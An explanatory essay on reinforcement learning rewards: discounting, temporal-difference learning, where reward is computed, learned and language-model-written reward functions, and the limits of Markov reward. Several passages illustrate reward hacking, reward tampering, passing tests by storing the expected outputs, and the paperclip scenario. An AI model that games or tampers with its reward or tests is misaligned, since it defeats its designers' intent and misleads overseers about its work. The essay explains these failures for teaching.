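# Where an agent's rewards come from, and whether human life has a reward function

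## Reward, return and goals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by acting and observing the results, without being shown the correct action. At each step it receives a number, the reward signal, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total over time. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from food and pain. The agent's eventual behaviour depends heavily on the reward function, the rule that turns states, actions or observations into the reward signal.

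That rule is easy to write down for a board game. Two interviewers have asked leading researchers about much harder cases. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode (2020), Fridman asked Silver, the lead researcher on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, what the reward function of human life is. Silver described a series of levels running from physics through evolution to brains. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton in *Richard Sutton* (2025). Sutton invented many of the field's main techniques and won the 2024 Turing Award for them. Patel asked him what the reward function would be for a general, human-level agent that never stops learning, and whether it would reward predicting the world or having some specific effect on it.

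"The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton answered. In chess, the reward is for winning the game, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. Animals in general, he said, are rewarded for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He thinks there should also be a component for the agent's increasing understanding of its environment. This would be "sort of an intrinsic motivation", meaning a reward for learning itself rather than for an outcome such as food or a won game.

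The choice of reward function is arbitrary in that the learning methods work on any function, but it shapes everything the agent does. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a hiker in a forest. If the reward rises as the hiker gets closer to a stream, an effective learner ends up at the stream. If the reward comes from eating tasty food, the hiker ends up cooking. Sutton's reply includes rewards for chess, squirrels and animals, but for the general agent Patel had asked about, he specifies only a component for understanding and leaves the full function open.

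### The loop, the policy and the return

Abel describes the interaction between agent and environment as two steps that repeat indefinitely. First the agent receives an observation and a reward, then it learns from them and takes an action. Sutton describes the interaction as a stream of sensation, action and reward that runs for the agent's whole life, and he defines intelligence as changing the actions to increase the rewards.

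An agent usually observes only part of the state of the world. A robot in a building may see a door that looks like twenty others, and the right move depends on which one it is. So the agent keeps an internal state, a running summary of what it has seen and done. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on that state. A policy can be a simple lookup table ("at the junction, turn left") or a large neural network, and it may pick actions at random with set probabilities.

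The agent's objective is the return: the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes it for an agent at time $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away contributes $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$ to the return, and one that lies 17 steps away contributes 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by being quick. With $\gamma = 0$ it cares only about the next reward. A value below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards themselves have a limit.

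The discount factor changes what the agent is after, so two agents with identical reward functions can behave differently if one discounts future rewards more heavily. Murphy notes that discounting amounts to assuming a chance of $1-\gamma$ that everything stops at the next step. An agent that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ therefore behaves as if it had about 20 steps, or two seconds, left. Patel raised the opposite case with Sutton, that of a founder who works for ten years towards a single payout. If that founder were an agent that acted once a day, $\gamma = 0.99$ would shrink the payout to practically nothing at the start. For the payout to keep a third of its weight, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.9997.

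### Learning from a guess

Long delays between actions and rewards create another difficulty, called credit assignment. In Abel's example, a student studies for weeks, eats a bowl of cereal the night before the test, and gets a top mark. The mark alone doesn't show whether the studying or the cereal led to it.

The standard remedy is a value function, which predicts the return from a given situation. Murphy defines it as the exact expected return under a particular policy. A working agent doesn't know that quantity and uses a learned estimate, which in practice is often also called the value function. Sutton explained its use to Patel with chess. The goal is to win, but taking an opponent's piece raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that took the piece. Sutton thinks the same happens in the startup, where progress makes the founder believe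 that success is more likely, and that change in belief rewards the steps along the way.

The method behind this is temporal-difference learning. It rests on a simple property of the return, namely that the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step: $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. A good set of estimates should obey the same relation. When they don't, the agent nudges the earlier estimate towards the later one:

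$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimate for the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and $r$ is the reward received in moving from $s$ to $s'$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the new estimate based on $r$ and $V(s')$ minus the old estimate $V(s)$.

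Suppose a mouse hears a sound, runs to a corner, and finds cheese there. The two states are "sound" and "corner". Running from the first to the second brings no reward. Eating the cheese brings a reward of 1 and ends the trial, so no further reward follows. Let $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and let both estimates start at zero.

On the first trial the mouse hears the sound and reaches the corner. The error for "sound" is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, so nothing changes. Then it eats, and the error for "corner" is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. Half of that goes into the estimate, and $V(\text{corner})$ becomes 0.5. On the second trial the corner already has a value when the mouse arrives there, so the error for "sound" is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$ and $V(\text{sound})$ rises to 0.225. The next trials go on in the same way:

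| Trial | Error for "sound" | New V(sound) | Error for "corner" | New V(corner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

With enough trials, $V(\text{corner})$ approaches 1, $V(\text{sound})$ approaches 0.9, and both errors approach zero. The cheese still brings a reward of 1 every time, but the mouse now predicts it and has nothing left to learn from it. If someone then removes the cheese, the mouse reaches the corner and gets a reward of 0. The error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, and the mouse learns from it by lowering the corner's value to 0.5.

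The mouse also needs a way to learn where to run. One common design uses the error to adjust the policy as well as the value estimates. Suppose that after the third trial the mouse turns the wrong way at the sound and reaches an empty corner with a value of zero. The error is $0 - 0.45 = -0.45$, and the wrong turn becomes less likely. If it had gone to the cheese corner, the error would have been $0.9 \times 0.875 - 0.45 \approx 0.34$, and that turn would have become more likely. Another design estimates a separate value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value.

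Patel wondered whether reward carries too little information to account for everything a person learns in a new job. Sutton agreed that an agent learns from more than reward. He described an agent with four components: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the current state, and a model of how the agent's actions affect the world. The model learns from all of the agent's sensations, and reward is "a small, crucial part" of what it has to capture.

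### Four things that go by the name of reward

A casual observer might call the sound rewarding, even though the mouse gets no reward when it hears it. This loose usage does little harm when the subject is a mouse and some cheese, but it does more when people argue about what an agent is really trying to achieve, because "reward" can mean any of four things.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each gram of dirt that passes a sensor into its bin. The reward signal is the number of points it receives at a given step, say 3. The reward function is the rule that assigns one point per gram. The value function is the robot's learned estimate of the points to come from its current location. The kitchen doorway might have a value of 40 because the kitchen has usually been filthy. The intended goal is what the owner bought the robot for, which is a clean floor.

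On an ordinary day all four agree, so the differences between them are easy to miss. If a guest mops the kitchen, the robot still goes there and collects nothing. Its value estimate was wrong, but the signal and the rule were fine, and a few more visits will correct the estimate. If instead the sensor sticks and registers 30 grams for a crumb, the signal no longer matches the rule the designer wrote. Learning then makes matters worse, because the more faithfully the robot learns from its signal, the more time it will spend wherever the sensor tends to stick.

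The gap between the rule and the goal is the only one that careful engineering of sensors and learning can't close. Suppose the hall holds 10 grams of dirt. If the robot picks it all up at once and stops, its return is 10. If it tips the bin out and collects the same dirt again every 20 steps, it gets 10 points each time, and its return is about 55 with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that discovers tipping has learned its task, as written, better than one that hasn't. Its reward signal is accurate and its estimates are correct, but the hall is dirty half the time. Researchers call this reward hacking. Murphy treats it as a problem of misspecified reward, in which the agent maximizes what the user wrote down rather than what the user wanted.

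Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead of for collected dirt would remove its incentive to tip dirt onto the floor. But the owner would then have to specify what counts as clean, how often to check, and whether the robot may keep the floor clean by locking the children out.

Sutton's answer to Patel moves between these senses without distinguishing them. Winning at chess is a goal that converts into a rule with no loss. Nuts are an outcome that some rule inside the squirrel might reward. Pleasure and pain are closer to the signal itself. Fridman's question to Silver is similarly loose, because he described the meaning of life as people trying to figure out their own reward function. A rule that produces signals in a person's head and a purpose worth having could be quite different things, as they are for the robot.

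### What "general" changes

In chess, a program's designer, its opponent and the spectators all agree on what counts as winning, and a few lines of code can check it. Most of the famous successes of reinforcement learning come from games whose rules already defined winning, so the designers didn't have to do the hard work of specifying a goal.

Patel relayed Toby Ord's point that MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Atari and board games, was a general framework for training specialists rather than a general agent, because each game needed its own training. Sutton replied that its makers had not tried to build one agent for all the games, and that the idea isn't limited to training specialists. He said that a person lives in one world, and that chess and Atari are different states the person encounters in it.

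That is a reasonable account of generality, but it makes the reward function much harder to write. A designer who scores separate games never has to compare them, but a single life has a single stream of rewards and a single return, so everything the agent might do has to go on one scale. If the cleaning robot becomes a household assistant, someone has to decide how many grams of dirt equal a missed dose of medicine. Leaving medicine out of the reward function is still a decision, because it gives a missed dose a weight of zero. Murphy repeats Nick Bostrom's well-known example of this sort of omission, in which an agent that earns reward for paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because the user forgot to mention people.

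Choosing a reward is harder for an agent that serves a whole economy than for one that serves a single firm. A single firm's profit is a number that could serve as the reward, but when an agent works for thousands of firms and their customers, one party's profit is often another's cost.

A partial solution is to give the policy a goal as an extra input. In this setup, which Murphy calls a goal-conditioned problem, the agent gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the state that the goal describes. One trained policy can then serve many purposes, which is useful if, as Patel remarks, lots of people would want such an agent to do lots of different things. Whoever gives the instruction chooses the goal, rather than the designer. But this doesn't settle what the agent should do when two people's instructions conflict, or how much damage it may do on the way to the goal.

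On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver argued that an intelligent system may well invent its own motivations and subgoals, but that without a clearly defined ultimate goal, there is no clearly defined problem to solve. Sutton is more doubtful that people could supply one goal for everybody. When Patel suggested giving AI systems prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents still raise their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Silver's and Sutton's positions are compatible, but together they raise a difficulty, because the mathematics requires a definite reward function and people have not agreed on one.

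## Where the reward is computed and who chose it

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward at every step. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dirt, it does so only because someone wrote that rule, whereas the dirt would be there without any designer. The diagram obscures this difference by making reward look like a feature of the world, as light and sound are. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, cites the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, for the convention that the environment gives the reward, and concludes that whoever designs the environment also designs the reward.

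### Why the reward sits outside the agent

The convention depends on where the agent ends. The usual rule is that anything the agent can't change at will belongs to its environment, even if it is part of the robot's or animal's body. A robot's wheels count as environment because they may slip or jam whatever voltage the agent sends to the motor. An animal's muscles and eyes also count as environment, as does the circuitry inside its skull that produces its reward signals.

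Reward has to be computed outside the agent's control because it defines the task. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, explain that an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum at every step, so nothing it did in the world would affect its score. They add that people can't easily do this, except with drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. The agent may still know a great deal about what it doesn't control. A chess player, for example, knows exactly what counts as checkmate but still has to find a way to reach it.

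Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for any machine, and they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent therefore needs some way to find out what its goal is. Building in one goal would restrict it to that goal, and explaining the goal would require language, which rules out even a dog. So they add a channel with the simplest possible meaning, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the current situation is. Everything the agent perceives is then a pair of an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, "warm" comes with 1.0, "hot" with 0.3, and both "cold" and "roasting" with 0. The environment is a probability distribution

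$$\mu(o_k r_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \ldots o_{k-1} r_{k-1} a_{k-1})$$

which gives the chance of each observation $o_k$ and reward $r_k$ at step $k$, given all the earlier observations, rewards and actions $a$. The goal is part of $\mu$. To set a new task, an experimenter changes the environment and leaves the agent alone.

Legg and Hutter require the rewards in any environment to add up to no more than 1, so that they don't have to choose a discount factor. A chess program can meet that condition, but it seems strange to require it of the universe. They answer that a universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. Reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and the most accurate framework would include a separate goal system that interprets that state and rewards the agent accordingly. For example, the heat of a room is part of the environment's state, but the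 goal system assigns that heat a reward of 0.3. They treat the goal system as part of the environment only because that is sufficient for their purposes.

### A critic in the animal's head

Barto and Şimşek's *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* makes the same separation for animals. It calls the component that produces reward the critic and places it "in an animal's head". The agent is only the part that learns and decides, and its environment has two parts. For a mouse, the external environment is the room, the cheese and the cat. The internal environment is everything in the body that the agent has to deal with but can't set at will, including blood sugar, body temperature and the critic.

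This division explains how the same cheese can bring different rewards. Suppose the mouse's critic sends a signal of 1 for cheese on an empty stomach and 0.2 on a full one. Similarly, a pat on the head becomes reward only when the internal environment turns it into a signal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that psychologists use "reward" for the object or event, such as the cheese or the pat, while a learning algorithm receives a reward signal. They also prefer to call the agent's output a decision instead of an action, because the muscles, which are in the internal environment, produce the action.

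If every reward signal comes from inside the animal, being internal can't distinguish curiosity from hunger. Barto and Şimşek distinguish them by the purpose of the reward function. An extrinsic reward function serves one particular problem, such as backgammon, while an intrinsic one helps the agent learn skills that are useful for many problems. They tried intrinsic reward in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell and other objects. In one version, the agent's reward was proportional to its error in predicting striking events, such as the light coming on. As it learned to predict the light, the reward faded and it moved on to something else.

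The same light switch therefore gives reward to a beginner but not to an expert. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe a variant by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. The choice between these rules matters because an agent rewarded for correct predictions could collect a lot of reward by staring at a blank wall, and one rewarded for errors could do the same by watching static on a screen.

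Singh and colleagues say that their division of the environment doesn't materially change the framework, and mathematically it doesn't. But the division shows that the critic is a separate mechanism with its own origin, which in animals is evolution.

### Reward as the agent's own evaluation

Another view removes the reward arrow from the diagram, so the environment only changes state and reward is the agent's own evaluation of what it observes. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has defended this view in an essay, and Mathewson finds it in earlier research on curiosity and on evolved reward functions. The agent still can't change how it evaluates observations during its lifetime, so it can't give itself whatever reward it likes.

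The view fits how people ordinarily speak. If rain falls on a farm and on a wedding next door, it would be odd to say that the sky sends the farmer a reward and the couple a punishment, because the difference lies in what they want. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises a related habit in the field of concentrating on modelling environments and neglecting agents, which it calls the environment spotlight. A researcher with that habit will tend to put the reward in the environment too, without asking whether it belongs there.

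In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. Dewey therefore moves the evaluation into the agent. The agent receives observations but no rewards, and it scores the whole history of observations and actions with a utility function $U$ supplied by the designer. It compares plans by the expected value of $U(h_m)$, where $h_m$ is the history up to the last step $m$, whereas a reinforcement learner compares them by the expected sum of the rewards it will receive, $r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_m$.

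One objection is that an agent that maximizes a utility function $U$ over histories is really a reinforcement learner. A designer could define the reward at each step as the change in utility, $r_k = U(h_k) - U(h_{k-1})$. These rewards add up to $U(h_m) - U(h_0)$. Since $U(h_0)$ is the same for every plan, an agent that maximizes total reward would rank all plans the same way as the agent that maximizes utility.

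The equivalence holds only while the rewards arrive as defined. If a plan includes breaking the device that reports them, the reinforcement learner counts whatever numbers it expects from the broken device. Dewey's agent applies $U$ to the history in which it broke the device, and the designer may have given that history a low score. So where the evaluation happens matters most for an agent that can interfere with it. Dewey also considers a larger change, in which agents start without knowing $U$ and learn about it from evidence.

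### One robot drawn both ways

The cleaning robot fits either diagram. Suppose it has a camera, a scale in its bin, and a few lines of code that award one point per gram. With the code in the environment, the agent receives a picture, a weight of 3 grams and a reward of 3. With the code in the agent, it receives the picture and the weight, and its own function $R$ turns 3 grams into 3 points. If $h$ is the history so far, including the latest action, and $o$ is the new observation, the two descriptions are related by

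$$\mu(o, r \mid h) = \begin{cases} \mu(o \mid h) & \text{if } r = R(h, o) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent gets the same reward after any given history under both descriptions, so its temporal-difference errors, value estimates and policy are also the same. If the robot learns to tip out its bin under one description, it also does so under the other.

Mathewson notes that an external reward lets researchers compare agents fairly, because one rule scores them all. If a rival manufacturer's robot awards itself ten points a gram, a buyer can't tell from its higher total whether it is the better robot. On the other hand, an internal reward function is built into the robot, so nobody has to install scoring code in each new house, and someone who builds a simulated house for training can leave reward out of it.

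An agent with its own scoring function can also apply it to imagined situations, which helps with planning. An agent can do the same when the environment computes the reward, if the designer tells it how the reward works.

Whether we call the scale part of the environment or part of the agent doesn't determine whether the robot can reach it. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better. If the robot learns to press on its own scale, it has gained control of part of the process that produces its reward. This is a form of reward tampering, which is a separate problem from where to draw the boundary.

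The two descriptions also don't explain why a gram of dirt should be worth a point. That depends on who wrote the rule and what they were trying to achieve.

### Game scores and hand-written formulas

Mathewson calls the task of finding a suitable reward the reward problem, and distinguishes it from the problem of maximising a reward that already exists. Even in Go, which seems to leave the least to decide, the developers of AlphaGo had to make a choice. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, and a program calculated it from the final position. But Go has several rule sets, which disagree about the result in rare cases, and a computer needs a definite score for every possible game. The developers chose the Tromp-Taylor rules, which provide one.

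In longer games, designers often add rewards of their own. OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota, learned from a weighted sum of several signals in the game. Dota experts on the project chose the signals and weights at the start and adjusted them only a handful of times. An agent the team trained on wins and losses alone learned roughly ten times more slowly. The extra signals help because they arrive often, but each is based on a guess about what leads to winning.

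Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo shows how such a guess can fail. Its designers rewarded progress around the track and penalized going out of bounds, hitting a wall or losing traction. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent, collecting progress rewards without risking a collision. The designers then added a reward for overtaking. The game software had already been supplying the cars' positions, but the designers had not previously chosen to reward a change in their order.

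Even in Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, someone wrote the code that gives more reward the longer the pole stays up. Mathewson concludes that "rewards come from humans" in every environment Mathewson knows of, but wants people to stop writing reward functions by hand, because each new task needs another one and nobody programs the real world. These positions are compatible because people can convey a judgement without turning it into code. For example, they can demonstrate the task and let an algorithm infer a reward function that would explain what they did.

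Mathewson's claim is less convincing when it extends to reward functions that an evolutionary search might find by itself. Mathewson argues that people would still judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or interesting. But people also judge the behaviour of wild animals, whose rewards they did not supply.

### Learned, checked and judged rewards

When people can recognise good work but can't write a formula for it, designers often learn the reward function from comparisons. Raters look at two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers to a question, and pick the better one. A model then learns to give each piece a score that accounts for their choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores:

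$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

If the model scores the answers 3 and 1, it predicts that raters will choose the first 88% of the time. If they actually choose it 60% of the time, training will push the scores together until they differ by about 0.4. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so the comparisons don't show whether either answer is good in absolute terms.

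Once the model exists, a computer produces the reward without further human input. The reward depends on the features of the answer that predicted the raters' choices, which may include some the raters never consciously considered. The designer chose the raters, the question they answered and the pairs they saw. Mathewson notes that people are sometimes lazy, and that they disagree with one another and with themselves from one day to the next. A learned model smooths this out, but it also reduces real disagreement to a single score. Mathewson also worries about cases where the people who shape the reward are not the people affected by the agent's behaviour.

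Proofs and computer programs can be tested more strictly. A proof checker is software that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the reward is 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for anything else, it doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. But someone still has to write the statement to be proved. Suppose a designer wants a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, but writes "by at most two" in the formal version. The agent can then pair each prime with itself and earn the reward with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The checker correctly accepts this proof, even though it proves a different theorem from the one the designer intended.

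Tests for programs are looser, because they check only some inputs. If a designer tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that just stores those three lists in sorted order earns full reward. The computer correctly reports that all the tests passed, and the designer's mistake was treating three passes as evidence of a general sorting method.

For an essay or a piece of advice there may be no such check, so designers sometimes use another language model as a judge, which scores the agent's answer against a written standard. The score depends on the answer, the wording of the standard, and how the judge's training leads it to interpret that wording. Responsibility for the reward is then shared more widely. If the standard requires a complete answer and the judge tends to give long answers higher scores, the agent will learn to write at length, even though neither the person who wrote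 the standard nor the judge's developer decided to reward length.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function. Someone describes the desired behaviour in ordinary words, the model writes a short program, and that program computes the reward at each step from variables in the simulation. The language model takes no further part in the agent's training, but its code determines which variables affect the reward and by how much.

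*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this on instructions about how to carry out a task. In the Rescue World simulation, an agent has to deliver supplies, finish one type before starting another, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying anything. In a household scene, it moves apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them, and stays away from a stool on its egg trips. In a kitchen, it makes a salad, chopping the ingredients in a given order.

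An ordinary reward function $r(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action, so it can't penalise a switch from one type of supply to another unless the state records the last delivery. In Qian and colleagues' method, L2HR, the language model writes two reward functions for an agent that works through subtasks. The high-level function $r_H(o^-, s, o)$ scores the choice of the next subtask $o$ given the previous subtask $o^-$ and the state $s$. The low-level function $r_L(s, o, a)$ scores each small action within the current subtask, so it can apply the stool penalty only when the agent is dealing with an egg.

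GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 24 candidates for each setting. The researchers discarded faulty code, trained agents on the rest, and kept the agents that still completed the task. The kitchen used fixed low-level behaviour, so it needed only the high-level function. The table gives the share of the remaining agents that achieved the highest possible score. The researchers computed the scores with rewards they wrote by hand for the task and the instructions.

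| Simulation | Ordinary reward function | L2HR |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 12.5% | 69% |
| Household scene | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 10% | 93% |

Thirty people also rated videos from Rescue World and the kitchen on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each agent. In Rescue World, the L2HR agents averaged 4.64 for overall alignment with the instructions, compared with 3.46 for the others. The averages for the chopping order in the kitchen were 4.47 and 1.70.

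Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. In Rescue World and the household scene, the ordinary function lacked a fact that the instruction depended on, and GPT-4o often made up for this by using variables that didn't exist or by guessing the last item from the agent's location. A designer could have fixed the problem by adding the last delivery to the state. The kitchen is a fairer comparison, because an ordinary function could have expressed the chopping order there. Only one candidate did, since the code had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion, while the L2HR code could refer directly to a subtask called "chop onion". People had defined those subtasks and supplied the basic reward for completing the task, so the language model wrote only part of the reward.

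*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method for building a reward function without running the environment. To learn a reward from comparisons, designers normally need examples of behaviour, including bad behaviour, and collecting examples of bad insulin doses or failed lockdowns could harm people.

First, two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, hold a structured conversation. They receive a description of the task and the variables the agent can observe, and they agree on a small set of features that might matter. For a pandemic, these could be the fraction of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The models write a Python function to measure each feature, and they estimate the range its total could fall in over a whole run. EARS then makes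 up outcomes by picking a random total for each feature within its range, and a person or a language model says which of two outcomes is better. EARS learns a weight for each feature from the answers, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features.

Suppose the reward is minus the number of critical cases minus $k$ times the strictness of the rules. A labeller prefers 10 cases with strictness 5 to 20 cases with strictness 2. Then $-10 - 5k > -20 - 2k$, so $k$ must be below 3.33. The labeller also prefers 14 cases with strictness 2 to 10 cases with strictness 5, so $k$ must be above 1.33. Together, the two answers show that the labeller counts one unit of strictness as equal to between 1.33 and 3.33 critical cases. EARS chooses each new question so that the weights not yet ruled out disagree most about the answer, and it varies at most two features at a time to keep the question easy to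 think about.

The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two different goals for each task. Each goal had a true reward function, which they hid from EARS. They ranked 500 simulated runs by the learned reward function and by the true one, then scored how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. As a baseline, they asked a language model, Gemini 3, to write the reward function directly. Both methods received the same written description of the goal, either one that a careful person might realistically write or a very detailed one based on the true function's code. For EARS, Gemini 3 also labelled the comparisons.

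| Task and goal | Direct, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: strict, steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

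The biggest gain came on the insulin goal of minimising health risk. Direct prompting scored 0.16 on that goal with no description of it, and even a detailed description made little difference. For high average speed, which is a single quantity, direct prompting was already almost perfect. The two remaining goals were trade-offs, where a designer would most want help, and scores on both were low. When the traffic goal was to balance speed against safe distances, EARS scored 0.20 with the detailed description, against 0.17 for direct prompting, and with the realistic description it did worse than direct prompting. When the pandemic goal was to balance strictness against infections, EARS scored 0.32 with the detailed description.

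In other experiments, the labels came from the true reward function instead of a language model, and EARS needed no more comparisons than methods that learn from real runs. These experiments are closer to a best case. The true function couldn't score imaginary outcomes, so the researchers labelled them with a substitute fitted to the same 500 runs they later used for evaluation. They haven't tested EARS with human labellers, and they leave open whether people can judge outcomes that may be physically impossible.

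The weights in EARS may reflect a person's preferences, but language models select the features the person weighs, and they can use only what the agent observes. If a pandemic simulation has no variable for loneliness, the person's answers cannot give loneliness a weight.

### What the world supplies and what people choose

The reward in the insulin task comes from both the environment and a designer. The simulated patient's body determines the blood sugar, and the designer decides whether cost counts. An expensive dose that keeps health risks low could therefore score well under a reward function that ignores cost and badly under one that includes it, even though the patient's blood sugar is the same in both cases.

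There is a conflict only if "given by the environment" means that nobody had to choose. Silver and Sutton, for example, propose grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences in the world. Flattery that might win over a human rater won't change the reading on a heart-rate monitor, but someone must still decide whether to reward heart rate or sleep, over what period, and whether a lower reading is always better.

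How much of the reward a designer has to choose varies by task. Once a mathematician has stated a theorem correctly, a proof checker determines almost everything else. The rules of Go determine the result in all but a few unusual endings. In a pandemic, even perfectly accurate counts of infections and closed shops don't determine how to weigh illness against confinement, so the designer has to decide.

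## What a single number can express as a goal

Once a designer has decided how to weigh illness against confinement, they still have to express that decision as a reward function, and it isn't obvious that every such decision can be expressed that way. Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004 and quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". A scalar is a single number. The cumulative sum of rewards is called the return, and its expected value is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

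If the hypothesis is false, some goals cannot be expressed as a reward function, so neither a designer nor evolution could supply one for them. Fridman's question about the reward function of human life might then have no answer.

The hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute as it stands, because it doesn't define what a goal is or specify when a reward function captures one. Researchers have filled these gaps in different ways, and their conclusions depend partly on those choices.

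### A menu that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, but can communicate it only through rewards. Her task could take three forms. She might divide Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She might rank the policies, while leaving some pairs unranked. Or she might rank particular sequences of events, for example by preferring that Bob reach the exit within thirty steps. A reward function expresses her task if the returns from the starting state are in the order she wants. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, because standard algorithms use them.

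For each form, they found a task that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has just two states, with two actions in each. Suppose a kitchen robot alternates between serving lunch and dinner forever, and can serve fish or pasta each time. Its choice can depend on which meal it is serving but not on what it served before, so it has four possible menus. The owner accepts fish and pasta in either order but doesn't want the same dish twice in a day.

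Let $a_F$ and $a_P$ be the rewards for fish and pasta at lunch, and $b_F$ and $b_P$ the rewards at dinner. Every day repeats the first, so it is enough to compare first days. Both acceptable menus have to beat both unacceptable ones, but

$$(a_F + \gamma b_P) + (a_P + \gamma b_F) = (a_F + \gamma b_F) + (a_P + \gamma b_P)$$

The left side adds up the two acceptable menus and the right side the two unacceptable ones. Since the totals are equal, the acceptable menus can't both come out ahead, whatever the rewards and the discount factor. For example, suppose fish at lunch and pasta at dinner earn 1 point each, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$:

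| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable? | First day's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Pasta | Yes | 1.9 |
| Fish | Fish | No | 1 |
| Pasta | Pasta | No | 0.9 |
| Pasta | Fish | Yes | 0 |

The robot will learn an acceptable menu from these rewards. Similarly, a designer can make any fixed policy the best one by giving a point for the action it takes in each state, but a designer who can list those actions already knows how to do the task. The rewards also have to rank imperfect policies sensibly, because an agent in a complicated environment will rarely find the best one. These rewards give the lowest score to a robot that reverses the menu, even though the owner would have liked the reversed menu.

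Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. They checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Sets with less similar policies were less likely to have one.

The designer can fix the kitchen example by giving the robot memory. If the robot remembers lunch, the state "dinner" splits into "dinner after fish" and "dinner after pasta", and the designer can give 1 point for a change of dish. Both acceptable menus then earn 0.9 on the first day and the others earn nothing. *Reward Machines* (Icarte, 2022) describes a general tool for this, a small finite-state machine that tracks what has happened so that the reward can depend on sequences and conditions. *On The Expressivity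 of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't, again in an environment with two alternating states.

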